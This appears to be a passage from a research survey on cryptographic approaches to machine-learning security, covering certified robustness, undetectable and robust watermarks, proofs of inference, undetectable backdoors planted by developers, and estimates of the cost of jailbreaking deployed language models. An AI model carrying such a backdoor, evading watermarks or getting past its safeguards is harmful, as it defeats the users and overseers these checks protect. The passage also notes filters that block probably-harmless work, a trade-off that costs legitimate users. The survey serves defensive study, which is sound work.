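Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof considers the f for which this shift most reduces the probability of the top label. With two classes, that f has a flat boundary between them, perpendicular to δ. Even this f gives the top label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), which stays above ½ as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This bound holds however the attacker found δ, so unlimited computation does not help.

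The certified changes are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 lets an attacker change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change at radius 1.16 spread evenly over them would alter each by less than one level. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

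More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) eases this trade-off with an additional model that picks a noise level for each image. The reported gains on ImageNet are 8.6% to 17.1% at radii between 0.5 and 1.5.

### Robustness from digital signatures

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, limit the attacker's computation as well as the distance. They use an attack game:

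1. A challenger trains a classifier on random examples.
2. It draws a fresh example x with label y and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query the classifier and draw more examples. It then returns an input x′ that differs from x in at most b bits.
4. The attacker wins if the classifier gives x′ a wrong label. The classifier may also refuse to answer, and if the attacker has changed the input, a refusal means that the attacker loses.

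A classifier is computationally robust with risk α if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker that leaves the input unchanged still wins whenever the classifier misclassifies it, so α cannot be lower than the classifier's ordinary error rate.

The construction starts from any classification problem and any classifier h for it, however vulnerable. Each input consists of the original x, a signature on x, and the public key for checking it. An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy to the key to recover it after many bits have changed. The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. It answers h(x) if the signature is valid and refuses to answer otherwise.

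Every input has a fresh key pair. If the whole problem used one pair, the learner would have to receive the public key separately, and only someone with the secret key could produce examples.

Suppose the attacker may change 1,000 bits, the signature is 512 bits long, and the encoded key can still be decoded after 1,000 errors. Suppose also that changing 20 bits of x is enough to fool h. An unbounded attacker changes those 20 bits, finds a valid signature by exhaustive search and replaces the old signature with it, using at most 532 changes. A bounded attacker cannot forge the signature. It could sign the altered input with its own key pair, but replacing the encoded key would take more than 1,000 changes.

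The reduction loses almost no security because it runs the attacker only once. The attacker's chance of winning exceeds the ordinary error rate by at most its chance of forging a signature. If h is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and the attacker can forge with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, it wins with probability at most 5% plus 2⁻⁴⁸. Concrete estimates for signatures therefore apply directly to the classifier.

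The attacker can still force a refusal by spoiling the signature, which is a problem for a car that has to react to a road sign. For such cases, Garg and colleagues give a different construction that always answers. Each input carries many copies of a signature, which is valid in class 1 and invalid in class 0. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An unlimited attacker can turn any 0 into a 1 by computing one valid signature, so it wins on half of all inputs. A bounded attacker cannot compute a valid signature, and it cannot change enough of a class 1 input to spoil every copy.

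### Why some hardness assumption is necessary

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose unbounded attackers win noticeably more often than bounded ones in a game where examples are easy to generate. Anyone can train the classifier, draw an example, and write the statement "some input within b bits of this one gets a wrong label" as a logical formula whose solutions are adversarial examples. Solutions exist more often than bounded attackers can find them, and combining many such formulas widens the gap. This produces formulas that almost always have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve.

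If P equalled NP, a bounded attacker could find adversarial examples whenever they exist. The theorem does not show that the gap is enough to build signatures. Signatures need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. These functions require a way to generate hard problems together with their solutions.

Limiting the attacker's computation helps the defender little for some kinds of data. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier proof by two of the coauthors, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, for inputs whose coordinates are independent. If distance is the number of changed coordinates, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of them. The pixels of a photo are far from independent, so the proof does not settle the question for images.

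### When hardness hurts the defender

The defender's computation is limited too, because training has to finish in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They prove that, for a broad set of tasks, a learner with unlimited time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples if one exists, so data is not the main obstacle.

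A learning task can be easy in the ordinary sense but very hard to learn robustly. For one task constructed to show this, any algorithm that relies only on statistical averages over the data, as most known learning methods do, needs exponentially many queries to learn it robustly.

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) base a similar task on a standard cryptographic assumption related to factoring. One class consists of outputs of the Blum-Blum-Shub generator and the other of truly random strings. Each input also includes a bit that gives its class, so an ordinary learner only has to read that bit. Once an attacker overwrites it, the classifier has to tell the generator's output from random strings. This is easy for anyone who knows the two secret primes behind the generator, but a learner sees only examples and has to break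 the generator without them.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out a weakness in this task. The primes help the classifier recognise an intact output but not a damaged one, so it has to try undoing every possible change. For a 1,000-bit input, this takes 1,000 attempts if one bit has changed and about 2.6 × 10²³ if ten have.

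One construction uses an error-correcting code. Each input contains a label bit, which gives its class, and an encoded message. In one class the message is a random string x together with F(x), a single bit computed with a secret key, and in the other it is x with the opposite bit. Someone with the key can classify inputs correctly even after an attacker changes an eighth of the bits. Without the key, an efficient learner can do no better than guess once the attacker has overwritten the label bit. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist.

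### Does the difficulty of images hide a cipher?

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a "win-win" result. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task yields a one-way function.

In the argument, the attacker alters examples from both classes. A robust classifier can still tell the two sets of altered examples apart, so they must differ. But no efficient learner can tell them apart, because robust learning is hard. Two collections of data that differ greatly but look the same to every efficient algorithm are enough to build a one-way function. If the task has certain further properties, one can also build a weak form of public-key encryption.

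So either robust learning is feasible or cryptographers gain a new tool. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if photo classification contained public-key cryptography. Their optimistic reading is that efficient methods for learning robust classifiers exist for natural tasks, but nobody has found them yet.

The theorem gives only weak support for this reading, because it counts a task as hard to learn only if one efficient attacker can reduce every efficient learner to chance. ImageNet classification at radius 0.5 is not hard in this sense, since smoothed classifiers reach 49% certified accuracy and guessing would give 0.1%. The theorem therefore leaves open whether computational hardness explains the gap between 49% and human performance.

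More recent theory has not settled the question. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) asks whether every robust function has a close approximation that is both robust and easy to compute.

### Detecting an attack or repairing the answer

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two defenses against adversarial inputs. The attacker studies the trained model f and may submit any input, however far it is from ordinary inputs. All parties run in polynomial time. A detector must flag the input if f gets it wrong. A mitigator must either flag the input or give a correct answer of its own, and it may use fresh training data to do so. Neither may flag more than a small share of ordinary inputs.

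In classification, a detector becomes a mitigator by passing on f's answer along with any flag. A mitigator becomes a detector by flagging every input on which its label differs from f's, since each input has only one correct label and f must be wrong if the mitigator is right and they disagree.

This fails for models that generate text or images, because two correct answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level k is an input at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can handle levels up to about K.

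The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model its own answers. If K is one million, it takes about 2,000 rounds to reach an input that the model cannot answer. The attacker uses encrypted inputs and holds the key, so a detector cannot measure how difficult they are. A mitigator needs only about √K fresh examples, here on the order of 1,000, to answer correctly. The proof relies on strong cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it.

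A 2026 version of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proves that every learnable classification task has either a working defence or a single attack that fools all weaker defenders with inputs that look ordinary. The theorem applies when the stronger side has roughly the square of the other side's resources.

Public-key encryption gives a simple example of an attack that no efficient defender can detect or undo. Each ordinary input contains its label twice, once in the open and once encrypted. The attacker replaces the open copy with a random bit, and no efficient defender can notice the mismatch or recover the true label. The theorem does not establish whether the attacker or the defender wins for photographs.

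### Natural images and text

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their construction modifies a natural problem. They leave open whether image classification itself can be computationally robust.

A signature protects the exact bits of a file, but a classifier is supposed to respond to what the picture shows. Compressing a photo invalidates its signature without changing what the photo shows. The fresh keys also aren't tied to anyone's identity, so an attacker can create a new image and sign it. A camera with a permanent secret key would prevent that, but it would still sign a photo of a road sign with a misleading sticker on it.

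Signatures help even less with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's restrictions. The attacker writes the prompt, so there is no honest original for a signature to protect.

The distance limit also fits natural data badly. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) observe that people may not notice when an image is slightly shifted or rotated, and that no single distance measure captures all such changes. In text, a change as small as adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

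Döttling and colleagues also construct a task in which a small model can be robust if its trainer knows the distance measure in advance. If the attacker chooses the measure after training, the model must be about 250 times larger in their example. Each input contains several encryptions of its label under different, very long keys. A small model can store only a few of the keys, and the attacker picks a measure that allows changes to the parts of the input the model can read.

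Even without signatures, finding adversarial images might turn out to be hard. Garg and colleagues suggest that some trained models may have adversarial examples that are infeasible to find, and that researchers should look for ways to certify this. So far, no reduction connects attacks on an image classifier to factoring, lattices or any other well-studied problem. Trust in such a model would have to come from failed attacks, as it does for AES, but defences for classifiers have much shorter and worse records. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) describes severe overfitting in adversarial training, the main practical defence. Models trained this way resist attacks on their training examples much better than attacks on new ones.

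Giving the defender a secret does not automatically make the attacker's problem hard. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about a detector except a secret string of bits. The attacker treats the string as random and searches for an input that evades the detector for many of its plausible values. An altered image that works for half of those values would succeed half the time, without the attacker learning the secret.

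## Which guarantees for AI systems already rest on a computational bound?

Besides signed inputs, other protections for machine learning systems rely on a limit on the attacker's computation. Reductions to cryptographic assumptions show that users cannot notice certain watermarks in a model's text, that a company cannot pass off a cheap model's answers as those of an expensive one, and that some data releases do not expose individuals. One reduction instead benefits a dishonest developer, who can hide a flaw from every efficient inspector.

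### Watermarks that nobody can notice

A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text that lets the model's owner recognise the text. Some earlier schemes made the model favour certain words, which changed its output noticeably. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a scheme that avoids this. In its attack game, a distinguisher can send any prompts to two systems. One is the original model, and the other is either the original or the watermarked version. The distinguisher must determine which. The watermark is undetectable if no polynomial-time distinguisher does better than chance by more than a negligible amount.

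The scheme works on text written as bits. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 17 bits can identify any token. For each bit, the model gives a probability p that the bit is 1. An ordinary sampler could draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and output 1 if u is at most p. The watermarking sampler follows the same rule but computes u from a secret key with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without the key.

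The owner's detector recomputes each u, without needing the prompt or the model, and gives the bit a score of ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. The average score is 1 in text written without the key. In watermarked text, it is 1 + 0.69H, where H is the entropy of the bit (its unpredictability, from 0 to 1), because ones tend to occur where u is small and zeros where u is large. For a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average is 1.69.

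If every response used the same sequence of u's, the responses would resemble one another and reveal the watermark. The sampler therefore begins each response with truly random choices and tracks the probability of that exact opening. Once the probability has fallen to 2^(−λ), where λ is the security parameter, the sampler uses the opening as a label and computes each later u from the key, the label and the bit's position. The detector tries every possible opening as the label.

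The security proof resembles the one for counter mode. With a truly random function in place of the pseudorandom one, every u is fresh unless two responses share an opening, so the text has exactly the original distribution. Any two responses share an opening with probability at most 2^(−λ). A distinguisher that sees q responses therefore has a gap of at most

δ + q²/2^(λ+1),

where δ is the largest gap with which anyone with similar resources can tell the pseudorandom function from a random one. If λ is 128, the second term is only 2⁻⁴⁹ after a trillion responses. The scheme needs no assumption beyond the existence of one-way functions.

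Predictable answers remain unmarked. If the model is certain to reply "Paris", p is always 0 or 1, so u makes no difference. Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable scheme has this limitation.

The published detector also needs a lot of text, because the total score of n bits must exceed n by λ√n. If each token has 1.7 bits of entropy, or 0.1 per bit, the expected excess is 0.069n. With λ = 128, this passes the threshold only after about 200,000 tokens. The threshold makes false alarms negligible for texts of every length, but it is much stricter than long texts need. The score of unmarked text has a standard deviation of √n, so a threshold of 7√n would flag a long unmarked text only a few times in a trillion for each opening tried. An average watermarked text would pass that lower threshold after about 600 tokens.

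### Watermarks that survive editing

An undetectable watermark need not be hard to remove. The game tests whether an attacker can notice the watermark, but someone who changes enough of the text can destroy it without knowing it was there. Christ and colleagues prove that an attacker with fairly strong access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark.

*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) treats unremovability as a separate requirement, under which an attacker without the key can remove the watermark only by making the text worse. Text quality is hard to define mathematically. A broader impossibility result holds that attackers can defeat any watermark without loss of quality, but *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) points out that the result assumes a reliable way to judge quality. The best automatic judge tested in that paper had an F1 score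 of only 77.4%, a measure that combines missed and false detections.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) proves that a watermark can achieve the more modest goal of surviving random damage. The scheme replaces the sampler's randomness with codewords that look random to any efficient observer without the decoding key. The key holder can still recognise a codeword after errors. For language models, the watermark survives cropping and random substitutions at any constant rate below one half, if enough text remains.

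The decoding key is a list of small groups of positions. The encoder makes the bits in each group XOR to 0, apart from a fixed mask, and then flips some bits at random to hide the pattern. With groups of three and 10% of the bits flipped, a group XORs to 0 about 76% of the time, compared with 50% in random text. If editing raises the share of flipped bits to 30%, this falls to 53%. Over 16,000 groups, about 500 more would still XOR to 0 than expected by chance, a difference of eight standard deviations.

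Finding this pattern without the key is related to learning parity with noise (LPN), a version of learning with errors that uses arithmetic modulo 2. Christ and Gunn assume either that LPN resists attackers who run for 2^O(√n) steps, or that both LPN and the planted XOR problem resist polynomial-time attackers. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) calls these assumptions relatively strong. LPN also lacks the theoretical support that learning with errors has from worst-case lattice problems. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls finding such support a central open question and gives a partial answer for small error rates.

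*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that any watermark that is both undetectable and robust to errors yields a pseudorandom code, so designers of such watermarks cannot avoid these codes. They can, however, change the assumption that the codes' security rests on. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) uses a newer conjecture, which has had less scrutiny than LPN.

At practical sizes, the original codes are much weaker than the asymptotic proof suggests. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker with the public encoding key could in some cases detect the watermark with 2²² operations, which take a laptop a fraction of a second. The paper puts the security of the text version at no more than 75 bits for codewords of up to 2¹⁷ bits. Reaching 128-bit security would require codewords longer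 than 2²⁴ bits, or about a million tokens at 17 bits each. The longest model outputs the paper considers have about 33,000 tokens.

The text version also failed for a simpler reason. When Wang and colleagues tried it on a DeepSeek model, text of reasonable quality was too predictable for the original detector to find the watermark. They think image watermarks may still be practical, because an image generator starts from a large amount of random noise.

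All these detectors need a secret key, so outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses digital signatures instead, so that anyone can check for the watermark.

### Proofs that a provider ran the right model

A customer who pays for a large model cannot easily tell whether the answers come from a cheaper one. With a proof of inference, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that typically relies on a hash function or a discrete-logarithm problem. It then sends a proof with each answer. The provider wins the attack game if the customer accepts an answer that the committed model would not have produced. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

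A provider with unlimited computing power could cheat by searching for other weights that have the same fingerprint and give the answer it wants, but this search is infeasible for a bounded provider, just as finding a hash collision is.

Generating these proofs takes far more computation than generating the answers. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The proof is 183 kilobytes, and the customer can check it in 2.36 seconds. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) gives a proving time of 803 seconds per pass through the network and cites an extrapolation of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

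The 18-day figure assumes a separate proof for every token. A model can process a finished text in a single pass, so one proof could in principle cover many tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026), which is mainly about proofs of training, reported a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a 512-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about a quarter of a second per token for the operations the proof covers. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately, so many machines can share the work.

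Checking only a sample of the computation is much faster. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The customer can check them in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof grows to 3.4 megabytes, and a single check may miss cheating elsewhere in the network.

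Even a complete proof shows only that the committed model gave the answer. The answer may still be false, and the model may have been unsafe from the start.

### Computational differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

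Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record raises the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The guarantee limits the probabilities themselves, so it holds against attackers with unlimited computation.

In 2008 Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and Eran Omri defined a computational version. It replaces the set S with an efficient test A, which reads the result and outputs 0 or 1, and allows a negligible error:

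Pr[A(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(M(D′)) = 1] + negligible.

Suppose a hospital publishes a suitably noisy count of patients with some disease, together with an encrypted copy of all its records. An attacker with unlimited computing power could decrypt the records, so the release fails the original definition of differential privacy. It meets the computational definition if the encryption is secure.

The weaker definition is useful when nobody is allowed to see all the data. Suppose 10,000 people each hold one private bit and want to publish the total. If each person adds noise before sharing their bit, the combined error is about √10,000, or 100, times what it would be if a trusted hospital collected the bits and added noise once to the total. Secure multiparty computation, a set of protocols for computing on hidden data, lets the group add noise only once without such a hospital. The total is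 as accurate as the hospital's would be, but the group's privacy depends on the protocol's assumptions.

With a single trusted data holder, computational differential privacy offers much less. *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that it gives no advantage over the statistical version for many natural statistical tasks. The paper constructs the first candidate for a task that needs the computational version, but the task is artificial and the construction uses strong cryptographic assumptions.

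Computational privacy can also expire, because an attacker can store the hospital's encrypted records until someone breaks the cipher. Breaking the cipher would not weaken the noisy count's protection.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

A backdoor is a planted flaw that lets anyone who knows its secret control a model's behaviour. In the attack game, an inspector receives either an honest model or one with a backdoor and must tell which it received. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect by querying the model. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist. For some learning methods, they proved that no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor even with the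 weights and training data.

Here the limit on computation protects the attacker, who holds the secret key. The theorem shows what a dishonest developer could do, but it is not evidence that existing models contain such backdoors. It also assumes that the attacker controls training, which requires more power than tampering with some of the training data.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its methods build on an older idea called random self-reducibility. For example, suppose the correct answer to any input x is ax modulo a prime, for some unknown a, and the model is right on 99% of inputs. To find the answer for x, the user picks a random number r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is completely random on its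 own, so the model gets each one wrong only 1% of the time, even if x itself would trigger the backdoor. The result is therefore right at least 98% of the time. If the user repeats this 15 times with fresh random numbers, the probability that the majority answer is wrong is less than one in six billion.

This defence needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about how the attacker hid the backdoor. But it requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure. Photo labels have no known structure of this kind, since nobody knows how to work out what one photo shows from the labels of random images.

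### Where the defender has the advantage

The defender's successes so far depend on something the attacker cannot know or change in time. The owner of a watermark has a secret key, a provider must commit to its weights before it sees the prompt, and the user in the backdoor example picks r after the attacker has fixed the model. Each case also defines success exactly, for example as the output of one particular set of weights.

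Filters that block harmful prompts or answers usually have neither advantage. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that reliable filtering can be infeasible when the filter has less computing power than the model it guards. A secret key would not be enough to fix this, because a security reduction needs a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, and there is none. A narrower rule can be defined exactly. For example, if a system runs only programs signed by a trusted developer, an attacker would have to forge a signature to get around the rule.

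## Can the cost of attacking a deployed model be estimated like key strength?

Researchers have published measurements of what it takes to get past a language model's safeguards, in expert hours, computer operations and dollars. Each measurement applies only to one model at one time and to the attacks that the researchers tried, whereas the 128-bit strength of an AES key applies to every such key and has barely changed in 25 years.

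An estimate of key strength needs four things:

- **An exact winning condition.** A candidate AES key either decrypts the message or does not.
- **A best known attack.** For AES, this is still essentially to try every key.
- **A law for how the attack's cost grows.** Each extra key bit doubles the number of keys to try.
- **A cost to the defender that grows far more slowly.** AES-256 has 14 rounds and AES-128 has 10, so about 40% more computation multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹²⁸.

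Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering prompts and answers, and banning suspicious accounts. They do not fully meet any of the four conditions.

### What counts as success?

OpenAI's Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) write in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that people often disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules. If someone asks for help with plagiarism, for example, it can be unclear whether the reply gives only general information or enough detail to be useful.

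Testers therefore have to choose a threshold. The research nonprofit FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one area, such as chemistry or cyberattacks. For its report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's experts labelled 600 answers to check an automated grader. The grader missed 24% of the answers that the experts counted as successful attacks and wrongly counted 2% of the others as successful.

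FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. An attacker who finds an AES key can test it on a message, but a novice may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Getting a useful answer may therefore take more effort than the tests suggest.

Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks on a scale instead of recording only whether they succeed. Its draft scale for cyberattacks runs from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. In one example, a jailbroken model finds a software flaw called Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, but today it scores 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the grade depends partly on circumstances outside the model. *New framework grades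 AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating of this kind in November.

### Expert hours

AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack since then is evidence about the cipher people use today. But AI companies usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and they replace whole models within months. Very few people may also know the best attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies.

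The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one for every system they have tested. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Getting past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse took ten minutes, because a publicly known weakness could still be exploited. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

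That is about a 40-fold increase, or a little over five bits. The figure comes from only two models and does not carry over to other systems or other kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026), and a public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged.

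More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI also estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It assumes the attacker has a pool of ready-made candidates and tries each one on eight requests. Candidates that work on at least half go through about 100 tests in total. The expected cost is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of attempts per candidate, times the number of candidates the attacker tries before one works.

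In four of the five areas tested, the cost was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model in the fifth, biology, or for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any area. It gives the cost in these cases as more than $14,200. These estimates are rough. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the cost for Grok 4.5 in cyberattacks at $24, while the technical report puts it at $206.

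The figure of $14,200 comes from a statistical rule. If N independent trials all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/N. With 1,500 candidates, that bound is one in 500. Testing twice as many candidates without success would therefore roughly double the figure. It also doesn't cover attacks unlike those in the pool. According to the launch post, the result is "not a certificate of safety".

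Oddly, FAR.AI's estimate falls if a jailbreak must work on a larger share of requests, because the estimate includes the work of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and a higher threshold takes fewer tests to confirm. In an attack game with an exact winning condition, a stricter condition can never reduce the work needed to win.

These amounts are small by cryptographic standards. At Bitcoin miners' costs, $14,200 pays for about 2⁷⁵ hash computations and $102 for about 2⁶⁸, so the best and worst results differ by only about seven bits.

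Other tests measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If one attempt is the unit of cost, the usual formula gives about six bits of security for the first model and four for the second.

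### How fast does the attacker's cost grow?

A cipher designer can choose a longer key and calculate how much harder the cipher becomes to attack. AI developers also have several things they could increase, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them.

One defence is adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly attacks its own model and trains it on the results. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, such as recognising spam. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

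Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the amount the attacker needed.

Suppose, generously, that doubling the amount of adversarial training doubles the computation an attack needs. In one test, adversarial training used 0.001% as much computation as the model's original training. Making attacks need 2¹⁷ times as much computation would then take 2¹⁷ times as much adversarial training, which would use more computation than the original training. A cipher's user gets the same increase from a key that is 17 bits longer.

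This comparison is a little unfair to the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker in this study had to repeat the attack for each input. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak also does the work only once.

Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computation than defending. The larger models were also more resistant to a slightly altered attack, but no model reliably resisted one that differed more from those in its training.

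In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to measure the "work factor" used in classical security, the computation an adversary needs to break a system. They counted the operations that three attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. In one family of models, a 14-fold increase in size multiplied the operations needed by 20 for the most demanding attack but by 2.8 for the least demanding. A sensible attacker would use the least demanding attack, so each doubling of the model's size raised the computation needed by only about 30%. Part of that increase comes from running a larger model.

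Further training can also make a model easier to attack. For one model with eight billion parameters, the most efficient attack took 9 trillion operations per request before the developers trained the model to follow instructions. The number rose to 52 trillion after the first stage of that training and fell to 26 trillion after the last. A modern graphics processor can do 52 trillion operations in seconds. For another model, the most efficient attack took only 16% more computation against a version with dedicated safety training.

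A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. On clear-cut tasks, such as arithmetic problems where the attacker wanted the answer 42, the attack success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. It did not fall steadily on requests for harmful help, because attackers could find wordings for which an answer did not clearly break the rules. The researchers compare this to giving a judge more time, which helps the judge apply a clear law but does not close loopholes in a vague one.

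Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found similar gains from longer reasoning in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust if attackers could see the intermediate steps (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*). *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust.

Finally, a developer can make its filters stricter. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more attacks but stops more legitimate work, such as a company checking its own software.

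| What the defender does | Effect on the attacker | Cost to the defender or user |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles an AES key from 128 to 256 bits | 2¹²⁸ times the work | About 40% more computation |
| Doubles adversarial training | Less than twice the work | Twice the computation for that training |
| Doubles the model's size | About 1.3 times the work for the cheapest attack tested | About twice the computation for every answer |
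| Doubles the reasoning time | Less success on clear-cut tasks, but no steady decline for harmful requests | Twice the reasoning for every answer |

### From attacker effort to expected harm

Safeguards can reduce harm without making attacks infeasible if they slow attacks enough that most people give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to bound risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. The adversary in the paper is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

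The developer pays a red team, a group of people who attack the system on its behalf, and records how long they need to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It adds the time that real attackers would lose to account bans. A formula then gives the expected harm per year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. Safeguards lower p(t) because they make a novice take longer to get the same answers.

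Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and each needs 100 answers from the model to have a 5% chance of success. Without safeguards, they get five answers a day and need 20 days. If 40% of them would persist that long, we expect 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 successes a year. If evading the safeguards adds a quarter of a day per answer, they need 45 days. If only 10% would persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model and compares the result with its limit.

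A universal jailbreak posted online could reduce the 45 days back to about 20. The developer therefore keeps testing after release, pays people who report jailbreaks, and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the risk is on course to reach the limit. In one simulation, the risk took three months to reach the limit after every safeguard failed, because novices needed time to use the answers.

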